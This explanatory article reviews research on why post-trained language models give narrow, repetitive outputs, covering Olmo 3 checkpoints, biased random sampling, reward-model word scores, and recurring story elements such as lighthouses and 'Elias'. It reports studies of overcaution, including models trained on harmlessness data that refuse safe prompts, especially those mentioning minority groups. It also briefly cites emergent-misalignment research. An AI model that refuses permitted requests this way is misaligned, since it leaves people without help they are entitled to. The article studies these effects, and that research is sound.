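Training stages other than preference tuning can also narrow a model's outputs. To find out where diversity is lost, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints, or saved copies, from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. The checkpoints have 7 billion parameters each and consist of the base model and 12 models descended from it in three lineages.

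The Think lineage learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples generated by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct lineage answers without writing out its reasoning first, and its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources. Both lineages then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third lineage, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

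The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed the written reasoning before measuring anything. The table gives changes in mean embedding distance, averaged over the tasks and expressed in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
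|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, before training used any rewards or preference judgements, so the reward formula can't directly explain it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the SFT examples, since a model that imitates two similar teachers learns a narrow range of answers. Both teachers are themselves post-trained models, so their examples may well pass on concentration from their own training.

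The Instruct figures need some care because Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after that model's own SFT, when variety is down to 38% of the base model's. Instruct's SFT raises variety to 62%, so its broader examples restored about two fifths of what Think's narrow ones had removed. This fits the finding by Skobelev and colleagues that learning by imitation can either widen or narrow a model's outputs. DPO then had more to remove, which may be why it lowered variety by 23 points in Instruct and only 4 in Think.

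The reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, but much of it uses automatic checks, which give every correct answer the same reward, and the training runs are finite. This may be why RL-Zero still kept 93% of the base model's variety. RL-Zero models kept 99% when they were rewarded for following instructions about format, and 88% when they were rewarded for working code.

The RL-Zero models' answers stayed varied but were not clearly better than the base model's. The RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In story writing, they beat the base model in only about half of comparisons. They stayed varied partly because training had changed them less.

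Some of the variety that post-training removes is worth losing, because varied mistakes also count as diversity. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much all 16 answers differed from one another, then did the same for only the correct ones. If variety also fell among the correct answers, the model had become narrower and not just more accurate.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
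|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, more than nine tenths of the variety lost in post-training came from failed programs disappearing. On IFEval, most of the loss was real narrowing. Stories and opinions have no answer key, so their loss can't be divided this way, though some of the base model's variety there was probably poor writing. In story writing, the effective number of different outputs out of 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet a judge model chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

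Varied wording can hide the narrowing. For Think's stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Variety did not return when the Think models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the written reasoning did not cause the narrowing.

Think's largest losses included 79% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 78% on questions about contested values. Its SFT stage alone removed 64% on GSM8K, which contains harmless school maths problems, so caution about opinions probably doesn't explain all of the losses. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of harm-avoidance training, so the extra loss on contested questions could have come from that training or from the narrow set of teachers.

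### Random numbers and coin flips

Random choices make a cleaner test, because the right distribution is known and every option is equally harmless. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, to pick a whole number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. It gave the same number in 94.3% of calls, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread.

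Other requests for a random choice had similar results. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Five other instruction-tuned models also had favourites between 1 and 100, but mostly different ones: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2* reports that Qwen3 chose Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

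GPT-4o followed part of the instructions. Told to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, it never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it answered 1 in every call. When Jang and colleagues reversed a 70/30 split between A and B, it went from always answering A to always answering B. It also described the distributions accurately when they asked for the probabilities in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in their remedy for collapse.

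Raising the temperature did not help because the probabilities were already too uneven. On some targets, the top answer's log-probability was more than 14 higher than the second answer's, making it over a million times as likely. A 70/30 split between them would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

To see whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three smaller models with their base versions on five target distributions. They measured the mismatch as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

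| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three did badly on the two uneven five-way targets, but post-training made this weakness worse. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

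Not all extra training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on text and code, but without instruction tuning, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base model. Jang and colleagues also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model a little at a time. The distance rose as they added more of the changes, and rose further when they went past the full amount to 125%.

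Typicality bias in preference judgements can't be the whole cause. According to its developers, the Mistral model went through SFT without RLHF, yet its distance more than doubled. Training on examples that show one good answer per request might be enough to concentrate answers. If a prompt asks for a random number and the example answer is 7, the model is trained to say 7, and the example doesn't show that 3 would have been just as good.

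Harm avoidance is an even less likely explanation for these choices, because 42 is no safer an answer than 58, and Wednesday is no safer than Thursday. Strong concentration is therefore normal in post-trained models, and finding it in their answers about countries, names or religions isn't evidence that sensitivity caused it. GPT-4o's 78% for 42, one number out of a hundred, makes GPT-5.1's 84% for Japan less striking. Evidence for harm avoidance has to come from which answers a model favors, or from the same model concentrating its answers more on a sensitive question than on a harmless one with a similar number of options.

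## Whether training penalises sensitive categories, and what such a penalty can do

One premise of the claim about safe defaults is that training penalises sensitive content. Researchers had found such penalties before ChatGPT existed.

### Early filters

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which discards any text containing a listed word, whether the text is an insult, a news report about a minority, or something members of that minority wrote about themselves. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) mentions Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

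By 2021, researchers had subtler methods, known as detoxification. Xu and colleagues applied four of them to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method trained the model further on harmless text, and the others used a second model to steer its output or to pick the least toxic of several attempts. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text lower probability. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African-American English than on White-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, increased that gap to almost 400 times.

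Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of minorities occur often in toxic examples. Labellers who don't know African-American English also tend to mark it as toxic. The detoxification methods therefore learned to avoid the names and the dialect along with the abuse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) treats handling text *about* a group and handling text *by* its members as separate abilities a model should have. The first matters more for defaults, since a model that avoids the word "Muslim" will rarely make a character Muslim unless someone asks.

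### A score for every word

Reward models also learn from labelled examples, so they could pick up the same association. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for it in ten open reward models that did well on a public leaderboard. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3.

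The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma models scored about 256,000 tokens and the Llama models about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The results therefore include scores for answers that a chatbot would almost never produce.

Versions of "love" or "freedom" came first in most of the rankings. Some models ranked words for groups of people near the bottom. The smallest Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "blacks" −9.25, next to "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31 and just above several slurs. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its vocabulary, between "jihadists" and a fragment of code.

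Other sensitive words scored badly too. "Democrats" and "Republicans" were among the twenty lowest-scoring tokens for one model, and "Syria", "Crimea" and "Venezuela" were among the twenty lowest for another. But the lowest-ranked words also included "pathologist", "semesters" and "airlines", whose low scores are hard to explain by an effort to avoid offence.

Christian and colleagues repeated the search for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". Many group names scored badly on both questions, whereas a reward model that had learned to dislike a group should give its name a high score as the *worst* thing. When the researchers added the two scores, the twenty words with the lowest totals for the smallest Gemma-based model included "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians", but also "Whites" and "Germans". This looks more like avoidance of the subject than hostility to particular groups.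 In several models, non-committal words such as "subjective", "Depends" and "disputed" had the highest totals.

Those words are the closest thing in the study to a safe default, but their scores have a simpler explanation. "Depends" is a sensible answer to both questions, while naming an ethnic group as the worst thing ever is offensive and deserves a low score.

The researchers also compared the reward models with visitors to EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Sex" fell from about 70th to 2,022nd. However, "Electronics", which is unlikely to offend anyone, also fell, from about 78th to 3,966th. Visitors ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher, although a general penalty on upsetting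 subjects should have kept it at the bottom. The site's visitors are also not a representative sample of people.

### Whether harmlessness judgements explain the scores

Christian and colleagues suggest that identity groups appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected training examples, and that reward models therefore learn to give those groups' names lower scores. The same error has occurred in toxicity classifiers. They inferred this cause from the reward models' rankings and did not test it by changing the training data. They also note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to its developer's particular choices.

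An audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used collection of preference judgements, offers some support. For the harmless portion, crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies out of a model and then compared two replies. The audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion's prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful portion's prompts.

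The audit found an imbalance in the prompts, but the explanation requires one between preferred and rejected replies. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a word in the prompt can't by itself make one reply score higher than the other. A reward model can learn to penalise the word "Muslim" in an answer only if the word appears more often in rejected replies than in preferred ones, and the audit doesn't count how often it appears in each.

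The audit did find another way the data could reward bland answers. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were proper refusals or useful explanations of the problem. Another 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or said it didn't understand, instead of answering. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to score an empty answer above a risky one without learning to penalise any particular word.

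Some of the low scores may come from the pretrained model rather than the judgements. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models built on Gemma and on Llama, using identical preference data and settings. The Gemma-based reward models ranked words about relationships relatively high, while the Llama-based ones favoured words about achievement and freedom. The original models' probabilities showed the same difference before any reward training. The difference between the reward models shrank with more preference data and largely disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons. In one published pair of reward models, trained by a somewhat different method, a large difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

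The follow-up didn't test words for identity groups, but it shows that a reward model's score reflects both the judges' preferences and what the underlying model had already learned from ordinary text. A low score for "homosexuals" therefore doesn't prove that judges rejected answers containing the word.

A word's rarity may also affect its score. In the 2025 study, common words tended to score higher than rare ones. On the "greatest thing" question, this effect remained in five of the ten models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The pattern resembles typicality bias. But rarity can't explain why "homosexuals" ranked below nearly all of the 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary, because many of those tokens are obscure fragments.

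A direct test would train two reward models from the same base model, one on the original judgements and one on a version in which group names appear equally often in preferred and rejected replies. If the explanation is right, the second model should score the names higher than the first.

Even if the explanation is right, the scores are weak evidence of how the reward model treats ordinary requests. "Blacks" and "homosexuals" are bare plural nouns that many people find offensive in themselves. The low rank of "Black people", an ordinary phrase, partly answers this objection. But calling any ethnic group the greatest thing ever sounds like a claim of superiority, and a judge would be right to mark it down. A reward model could penalise that claim and still give the top score to a story with a Black hero.

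A reward model is also only one of the things that determine a chatbot's answer. In the reward formula, an answer's final probability depends on its starting probability as well as its reward. Names of groups were always unlikely answers to this question, so the penalty on them wouldn't determine which answer is most likely. In the smallest Gemma-based model, the average score was about −5.28, counting only tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share. Even at β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of "LOVE" relative to an average token by about 19,000. The extra penalty on "blacks" divides that word's odds relative to an average token by about 53, and "LOVE" would still be the most likely answer without that penalty.

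Comparing the finished models with their base models doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty either. Christian and colleagues note that "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" rank near the top in base versions of Gemma but not in the instruction-tuned versions or the reward models. Caution about religion might explain why "God" dropped, but it doesn't explain why "Pizza" did too.

### What a penalty can do to the other answers

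Suppose training does penalise sensitive answers. The effect on the remaining answers depends on the form of the penalty.

The simplest form is a cut-off, which removes some answers completely and leaves the rest alone. If the removed answers had a total probability of m, every remaining answer's probability becomes

new pᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (1 − m)

All the survivors grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change.

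This makes a cut-off a poor explanation for a strong default among countries. GPT-5.1 answered "Name a country, please" with Japan 84% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that Japan's share would have been 10% without the penalty. To reach 84%, 1 − m must equal 0.10 ÷ 0.84, or 0.119, so the cut-off would have to remove about 88 of the 90 percentage points held by other countries. It would have to remove countries at war, countries with controversial governments, and nearly all the rest, including places as uncontroversial as Norway and New Zealand.

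A cut-off pushes a model toward one answer much more effectively when nearly every possible answer is sensitive. Suppose a model is asked to give a fictional family a religion, and it names some faith 95% of the time and answers "not especially religious" the other 5%. A penalty that removes every named faith raises the second answer from 5% to 100%. So although a cut-off can't make Japan dominate a list of countries, it can easily produce a single bland answer about religion, and perhaps about politics.

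A cut-off can also increase variety. If a model gives one sensitive answer 80% of the time and five harmless answers 4% of the time each, removing the sensitive answer leaves the other five at 20% each, and the effective number of answers rises from 2.3 to 5.

The other form is a graded penalty, which lowers an answer's reward by an amount that depends on how risky it seems. If all sensitive answers lose the same amount and harmless ones lose nothing, the penalty acts as a softer cut-off, making sensitive answers rarer while leaving the ratios among harmless ones unchanged. A graded penalty can push the model toward a single answer only if it also penalises some harmless answers more than others.

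Very small differences in penalty are enough to push a model toward a few safe defaults. Suppose a model that suggests topics for a classroom debate starts with five equally likely ones and loses a little reward for each, depending on how much trouble the topic might cause. All the figures below are invented.

| Topic | Penalty | Cut-off at 0.1 | Graded, β = 10 | Graded, β = 50 | Graded, β = 200 |
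|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School uniforms | 0 | 33% | 40% | 69% | 98% |
| Homework | 0.02 | 33% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| Zoos | 0.05 | 33% | 24% | 6% | almost 0 |
| Gun control | 0.30 | 0 | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Abortion | 0.30 | 0 | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Effective number | | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The cut-off leaves three topics in equal shares. At β = 200, the graded penalty leaves only school uniforms, because they are slightly safer than homework. Suppressing homework matters most to this result, though hardly anybody would call homework sensitive.

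By the same arithmetic, Japan needs a reward advantage of 3.86 ÷ β to go from 10% to 84% against rivals that all earn the same reward. That is 0.39 at β = 10, 0.08 at β = 50 and 0.004 at β = 1,000. A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, like the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, could produce gaps of that size. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 earns 0.900 if its safety score is 1.00 and 0.882 if its safety score is 0.98, a difference of 0.018. However, OpenAI describes using that reward for safety-related prompts, and "Name a country" isn't one.

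So a graded penalty could create a safe default, even among harmless answers. But we can't tell from counting the chatbot's answers whether the default comes from such a penalty or from other small differences in reward.

Researchers with access to both a base model and its post-trained version could try to infer what training rewarded by comparing the two. In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues rearrange the reward formula so that an answer's log-probability after training, minus its log-probability before, serves as an implicit reward for that answer. To check that this method can detect a known change, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. Simple differences in log-probability gave too much weight to junk tokens that neither model would produce. Weighting each difference by the token's probability recovered the ten words best.

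Applied to defaults, the method would give every country, name or religion an implicit reward. If training penalises only answers above a cut-off for risk, the harmless answers should have nearly equal rewards. If the penalty rises with risk, rewards should fall steadily as people rate the answers more sensitive, even after allowing for familiarity. The rewards would still reflect all of post-training, including parts unrelated to harm avoidance.

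### Sensitive choices and neutral ones

A benchmark from June 2026 seems to let us compare how concentrated models' answers are on sensitive and neutral questions. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues gave seven commercial models 200 tasks, half in text and half with images, and told them to choose at random. They ran each task 50 times at temperature 1. One group of tasks in each half is labelled "Affective and Social Identity".

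Outputs collapsed severely on the neutral tasks. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same result in every coin toss, and GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time. Claude also gave the same number every time it was asked for a random integer from −10 to 10. When the four options were empty, most of the models still favoured the one labelled C. Across all the English text tasks, average normalised entropy ranged from 0.11 for Claude to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 means an even spread.

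Several of the social tasks produced equally strong collapse. Nearly every model chose an option with a "90% success rate" over one with a "10% failure rate", and all of them favoured an item marked "Recommended". Most also picked an item with "Only 1 left". But these tasks test framing and sales techniques, which have little to do with race, religion or politics. Zheng and colleagues had removed politically, historically, culturally and demographically sensitive terms from the benchmark to keep them from influencing the choices.

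Only two of the social tasks involve a person's profession, age or gender. The results differed between models, but firefighters, elderly people and young girls were chosen more often than they would be in an even split. This may be because nobody would object to choosing them, or because they stand out in a picture. On another task, models tended to choose "Maybe" over "Yes" and "No". This fits the high scores for "Depends" in the reward models, but "Maybe" is also a natural answer when there is no basis for choosing.

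Zheng and colleagues show scores by category only on charts, without figures, so the benchmark supports no precise comparison between social and neutral tasks.

Comparing a model's answers about a sensitive topic across languages can mislead, because the model may give less varied answers in one language even on neutral topics. Kimi K2.5's average normalised entropy on the text tasks was 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese, and its coin tosses went from a 36–64 split in English to 98% for one side in Chinese. If such a model also gave narrower answers about religion in Chinese, a researcher might wrongly attribute this to local sensitivities. A fair test would pair each sensitive question with a neutral one in the same language and format, such as a choice among four religions and a choice among four trees, and check whether post-training narrowed answers to the first more than to the second.

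### Models trained with and without harmlessness data

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would compare the variety of answers from the same model trained with and without harm-avoidance data. Several studies train suitable pairs of models but measure something else.

Chehbouni and colleagues come closest to testing whether training penalises sensitive categories. They took three older base models, chosen because they had no extensive safety training, and trained each with SFT and then DPO on three versions of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. One version had only the helpful portion, another had the full dataset, and the last left out every example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms. They then counted how often the models refused safe prompts that look dangerous.

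| Safe prompts refused | Helpful data only | All the data | Without identity-term prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Adding the harmless portion clearly caused the refusals, since little else changed. The effect of the identity terms is less certain. Removing them lowered refusals in two of the three models, but it also removed safety examples, so some of the improvement may just reflect less safety training. GPT-2's refusals of genuinely unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%.

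Differences between groups are harder to explain that way. The researchers also wrote safe prompts about discrimination and changed only the group mentioned. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". So harm-avoidance data can teach a model to treat the mention of a group as a warning sign, and the claim about safe defaults depends partly on this. But the user mentioned the group in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model would also avoid introducing such a group into its own story.

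The harmless data made "sorry" much more common, raising it from 0.1% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the helpful data to 20% after training on all the data. Outputs became more concentrated, but on refusals and failures to understand rather than on safe defaults.

Training can have this effect without a penalty if the example answers are repetitive. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the safety answers in its training data were less varied than the general answers on every measure it used. Models fine-tuned on repetitive safety data also tended to refuse harmless requests. A model trained on thousands of near-identical answers to a wide range of risky prompts may give the same kind of answer to harmless prompts that resemble them.

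Other matched comparisons measure ability or misbehaviour. *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) compared models fine-tuned with and without safety-aligned answers, and found that including those answers lowered scores on reasoning and programming benchmarks by 4 to 33%. These scores don't show whether the models' outputs became more or less varied.

OpenAI already has a suitable pair of models on a larger scale. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from its post-training data, then trained it against a reward model to answer every query. The paper tests whether training on incorrect answers makes this version and the ordinary safety-trained one misbehave more widely, and reports similar results for both. Asking each version a few hundred times to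 name a country or give a fictional family a religion would test the effect of safety training on defaults far more directly than any of the experiments above.

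## Names, jobs and settings in invented stories

In early 2026 a software engineer, Daniel May, noticed that chatbots kept writing stories about Elias Thorne. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that people only began searching Google for the name in late 2025, and that the character has since appeared in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. Depending on the chatbot, he keeps a lighthouse, makes clocks or works in a library. Stories are useful for studying safe defaults because researchers have searched one model's training data for the source of this habit.

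### Twenty thousand stories

Hamilton and Mimno gave four models five requests with almost no content, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, for a total of 20,000 stories and 12.8 million words. The three commercial models are small, cheap versions, but Hamilton and Mimno say larger models from the same families write similar stories.

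Another model then listed the first names, settings and occupations in each story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least two of the four models used, then picked out the most common ones with a statistical test for sudden drops in frequency. This left 11 core words (three names, seven jobs and one place), and at least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories.

| Core word | Share of stories |
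|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% |
| keeper | 48.1% |
| Elias | 26.5% |
| Mara | 16.7% |
| Elara | 13.1% |
| clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor, conductor | 1.9–6.6% each |

At least one of the words "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias" appears in 66.6% of the stories. At most 26.5% of the stories can be about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, because the name appears in only that many.

These shares pool four models with different habits. The next table gives each word's rate per million words of a model's stories.

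| | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Of the names Elias, Mara and Elara, Gemini uses Elias most, GPT uses Mara most and Olmo uses Elara most, while Claude rarely uses any of them. But all four models write about lighthouses. Claude does so most often, and 56% of its stories have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

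A larger study, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), also found that favourite names depend on the model, and that they differ by language too. It collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if there were 14 equally common names.

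Harm avoidance can't explain why a model uses one inoffensive name more than another, such as Elias more than Mara. The names that recurred in earlier models' stories were equally inoffensive. *Experimental Narratives* (2023), which compares stories about artificial humans written by people and by models, found that the models often used names like Alex, Ethan and Sophia. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the names a model used most, it began to repeat other names.

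The lighthouse is a better candidate for a safe default, since models from four developers share it. In poems, too, some word choices are common to many models and others are specific to one family. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems on 248 subjects. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems. "Plea" appeared in 26 to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on the model's size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's. "Plea" is not a cautious choice, so much of this repetition probably has nothing to do with avoiding offence.

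### The search for a source

People don't seem to write many stories about lighthouses or men called Elias, so the models' habit probably doesn't simply reflect how common these are in human fiction. Hamilton and Mimno checked 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021 and found "Elias" 2.7 times per million words. The rate in the models' stories was about 900 times higher. Lighthouses are also rare in amateur fiction. Of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 235 mentioned a lighthouse, which is less than 0.1%.

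Hamilton and Mimno then examined the public training data of Olmo 3, whose base model learned from about 3.9 billion documents, mostly written by people. They trained a classifier to pick out the fiction and found the core words only slightly more common there than in other web text. About a quarter of what the classifier marks as fiction is something else, but an error of that size can't hide a gap of several hundredfold.

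That left the post-training data, which contains 78,958 stories. Only 3.8% of them include any of the 11 core words. The table gives rates per million words, with Olmo's own stories in the last column.

| | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Olmo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
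| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

"Elara" is 90 times as common in Olmo's post-training stories as in web fiction, so the post-training data is a plausible source for the name. It is a much less obvious source for the lighthouse setting, since "lighthouse" is only about twice as common in those stories as in web fiction and "keeper" is less common. "Elara" is about 60 times as common in Olmo's output as in its post-training stories, and "lighthouse" is nearly 200 times as common.

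Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this search as tracing the pattern to its source documents. But finding lighthouse stories in the data doesn't show that they caused the pattern. Nobody has trained Olmo without those stories to see whether its stories still feature lighthouses.

The 3.8% figure may also make the puzzle look bigger than it is, because a model learns which answers go with which requests. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and users who want that usually name the characters. Such stories teach the model little about what to write when the user names nobody. Hamilton and Mimno don't report what share of the stories written for requests as bare as "Write a story" contain a core word, which is the relevant figure here. If most of them do, imitation could explain much of the habit.

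### From SFT to reinforcement learning

The core words appear in 3.0% of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of the 6,876 in the DPO data and 10.9% of the 3,408 in the reinforcement learning (RL) data. This increase across training stages does not by itself show that the later stages, which reward some answers over others, taught the model to prefer lighthouses.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, makes that conclusion doubtful. For each DPO prompt, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers featured lighthouses just as often, DPO would not have trained Olmo to favour them.

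The RL data consists of prompts, some with a reference answer to help the judge. The model writes its own answers, so a core word in this data is not an example for it to copy.

The developers also changed the mix of stories in the RL data. One source was full of role-play, so they limited each character to ten appearances. Before the limit, a character named Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in 57,819 samples, and three others appeared more than 900 times each. Removing thousands of these samples would raise the percentage of remaining stories that contain a core word, even if the number of lighthouse stories stayed the same. The developers set the limit to balance the data, not to remove anything offensive.

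The timing also fits poorly with this explanation. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety during SFT, the stage with the lowest share of core words. Someone could check this by generating 1,000 stories from each stage's published checkpoint and counting how many include a lighthouse.

WildGuardMix, a safety data set, has the highest share of stories with core words, at 22.8%. This is weak evidence of a direct link between harm avoidance and lighthouses, because the share comes from only 23 of 101 stories and its margin of error runs from about 16 to 32%. A data set unrelated to safety, designed to teach models to follow several instructions at once, has almost the same share (20.4% of 1,650 stories) and contributes about 15 times as many core stories.

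### Is the lighthouse story the safest one?

Hamilton and Mimno read some of the post-training stories and found crude humour and adult content, which Olmo rarely produces in its own. They therefore conjecture that alignment favours the stories safest for work. Some press coverage has given this idea more prominence than the evidence supports. Dellinger (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, opens by saying that nobody knew the reason "until now", then adds that safety guardrails "might" be involved.

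The conjecture predicts that models will avoid sexual, violent and crude stories and write mild ones instead, but it doesn't predict which mild ones. A simple cut-off would have to remove 99.5% of the stories without a core word to raise the share with one from 3.8% to 88.3%. The post-training data includes plenty of generic fiction, and lighthouse stories don't dominate any of the ten topics into which Hamilton and Mimno sorted it. The cut-off would therefore also have to remove a great many harmless stories without a lighthouse.

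A graded preference for milder stories could produce the rise from 3.8% to 88.3%. Under the reward formula, that rise requires a reward advantage of 5.25 ÷ β, which is 0.53 at β = 10 and 0.005 at β = 1,000. A slightly higher score for safety or for neat endings could produce an advantage that small.

A study of a larger Olmo model offers some support for the idea that post-training makes fiction milder. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter version the openings of 3,023 *New Yorker* stories and had it write the rest. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence.

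| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training reduced conflict from more than twice the human level to less than half of it. A general preference for calm, conventional prose would fit the results at least as well as a penalty on anything that might upset a reader. Such a penalty should also have reduced sadness, but sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable from SFT onwards. Surprise and curiosity fell sharply, though neither is offensive. Li and colleagues list several possible causes, including judges who reward conventional writing and example answers written in the style of task instructions, and say their study can't separate them. Part of the change may also come from the prompt, because the base model received only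 the text of each story, while the later versions received an instruction to continue it.

### Copyright, familiarity and borrowed text

Hamilton and Mimno also conjecture that models avoid copyrighted characters. This would have much the same effect as avoiding adult material, since fan fiction is common in the data and some of it is explicit. The two explanations make different predictions about stories that have either copyrighted characters or explicit content, but not both. A model avoiding copyrighted characters should drop an innocent story about a famous cartoon character and keep an explicit one about invented people, while a model avoiding adult material should do the opposite. Nobody has counted these cases separately.

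Copyright avoidance helps explain why the characters are invented. It can't explain why one of them is called Elara, since a common name like Sarah would avoid copyright equally well, or why the stories feature lighthouses.

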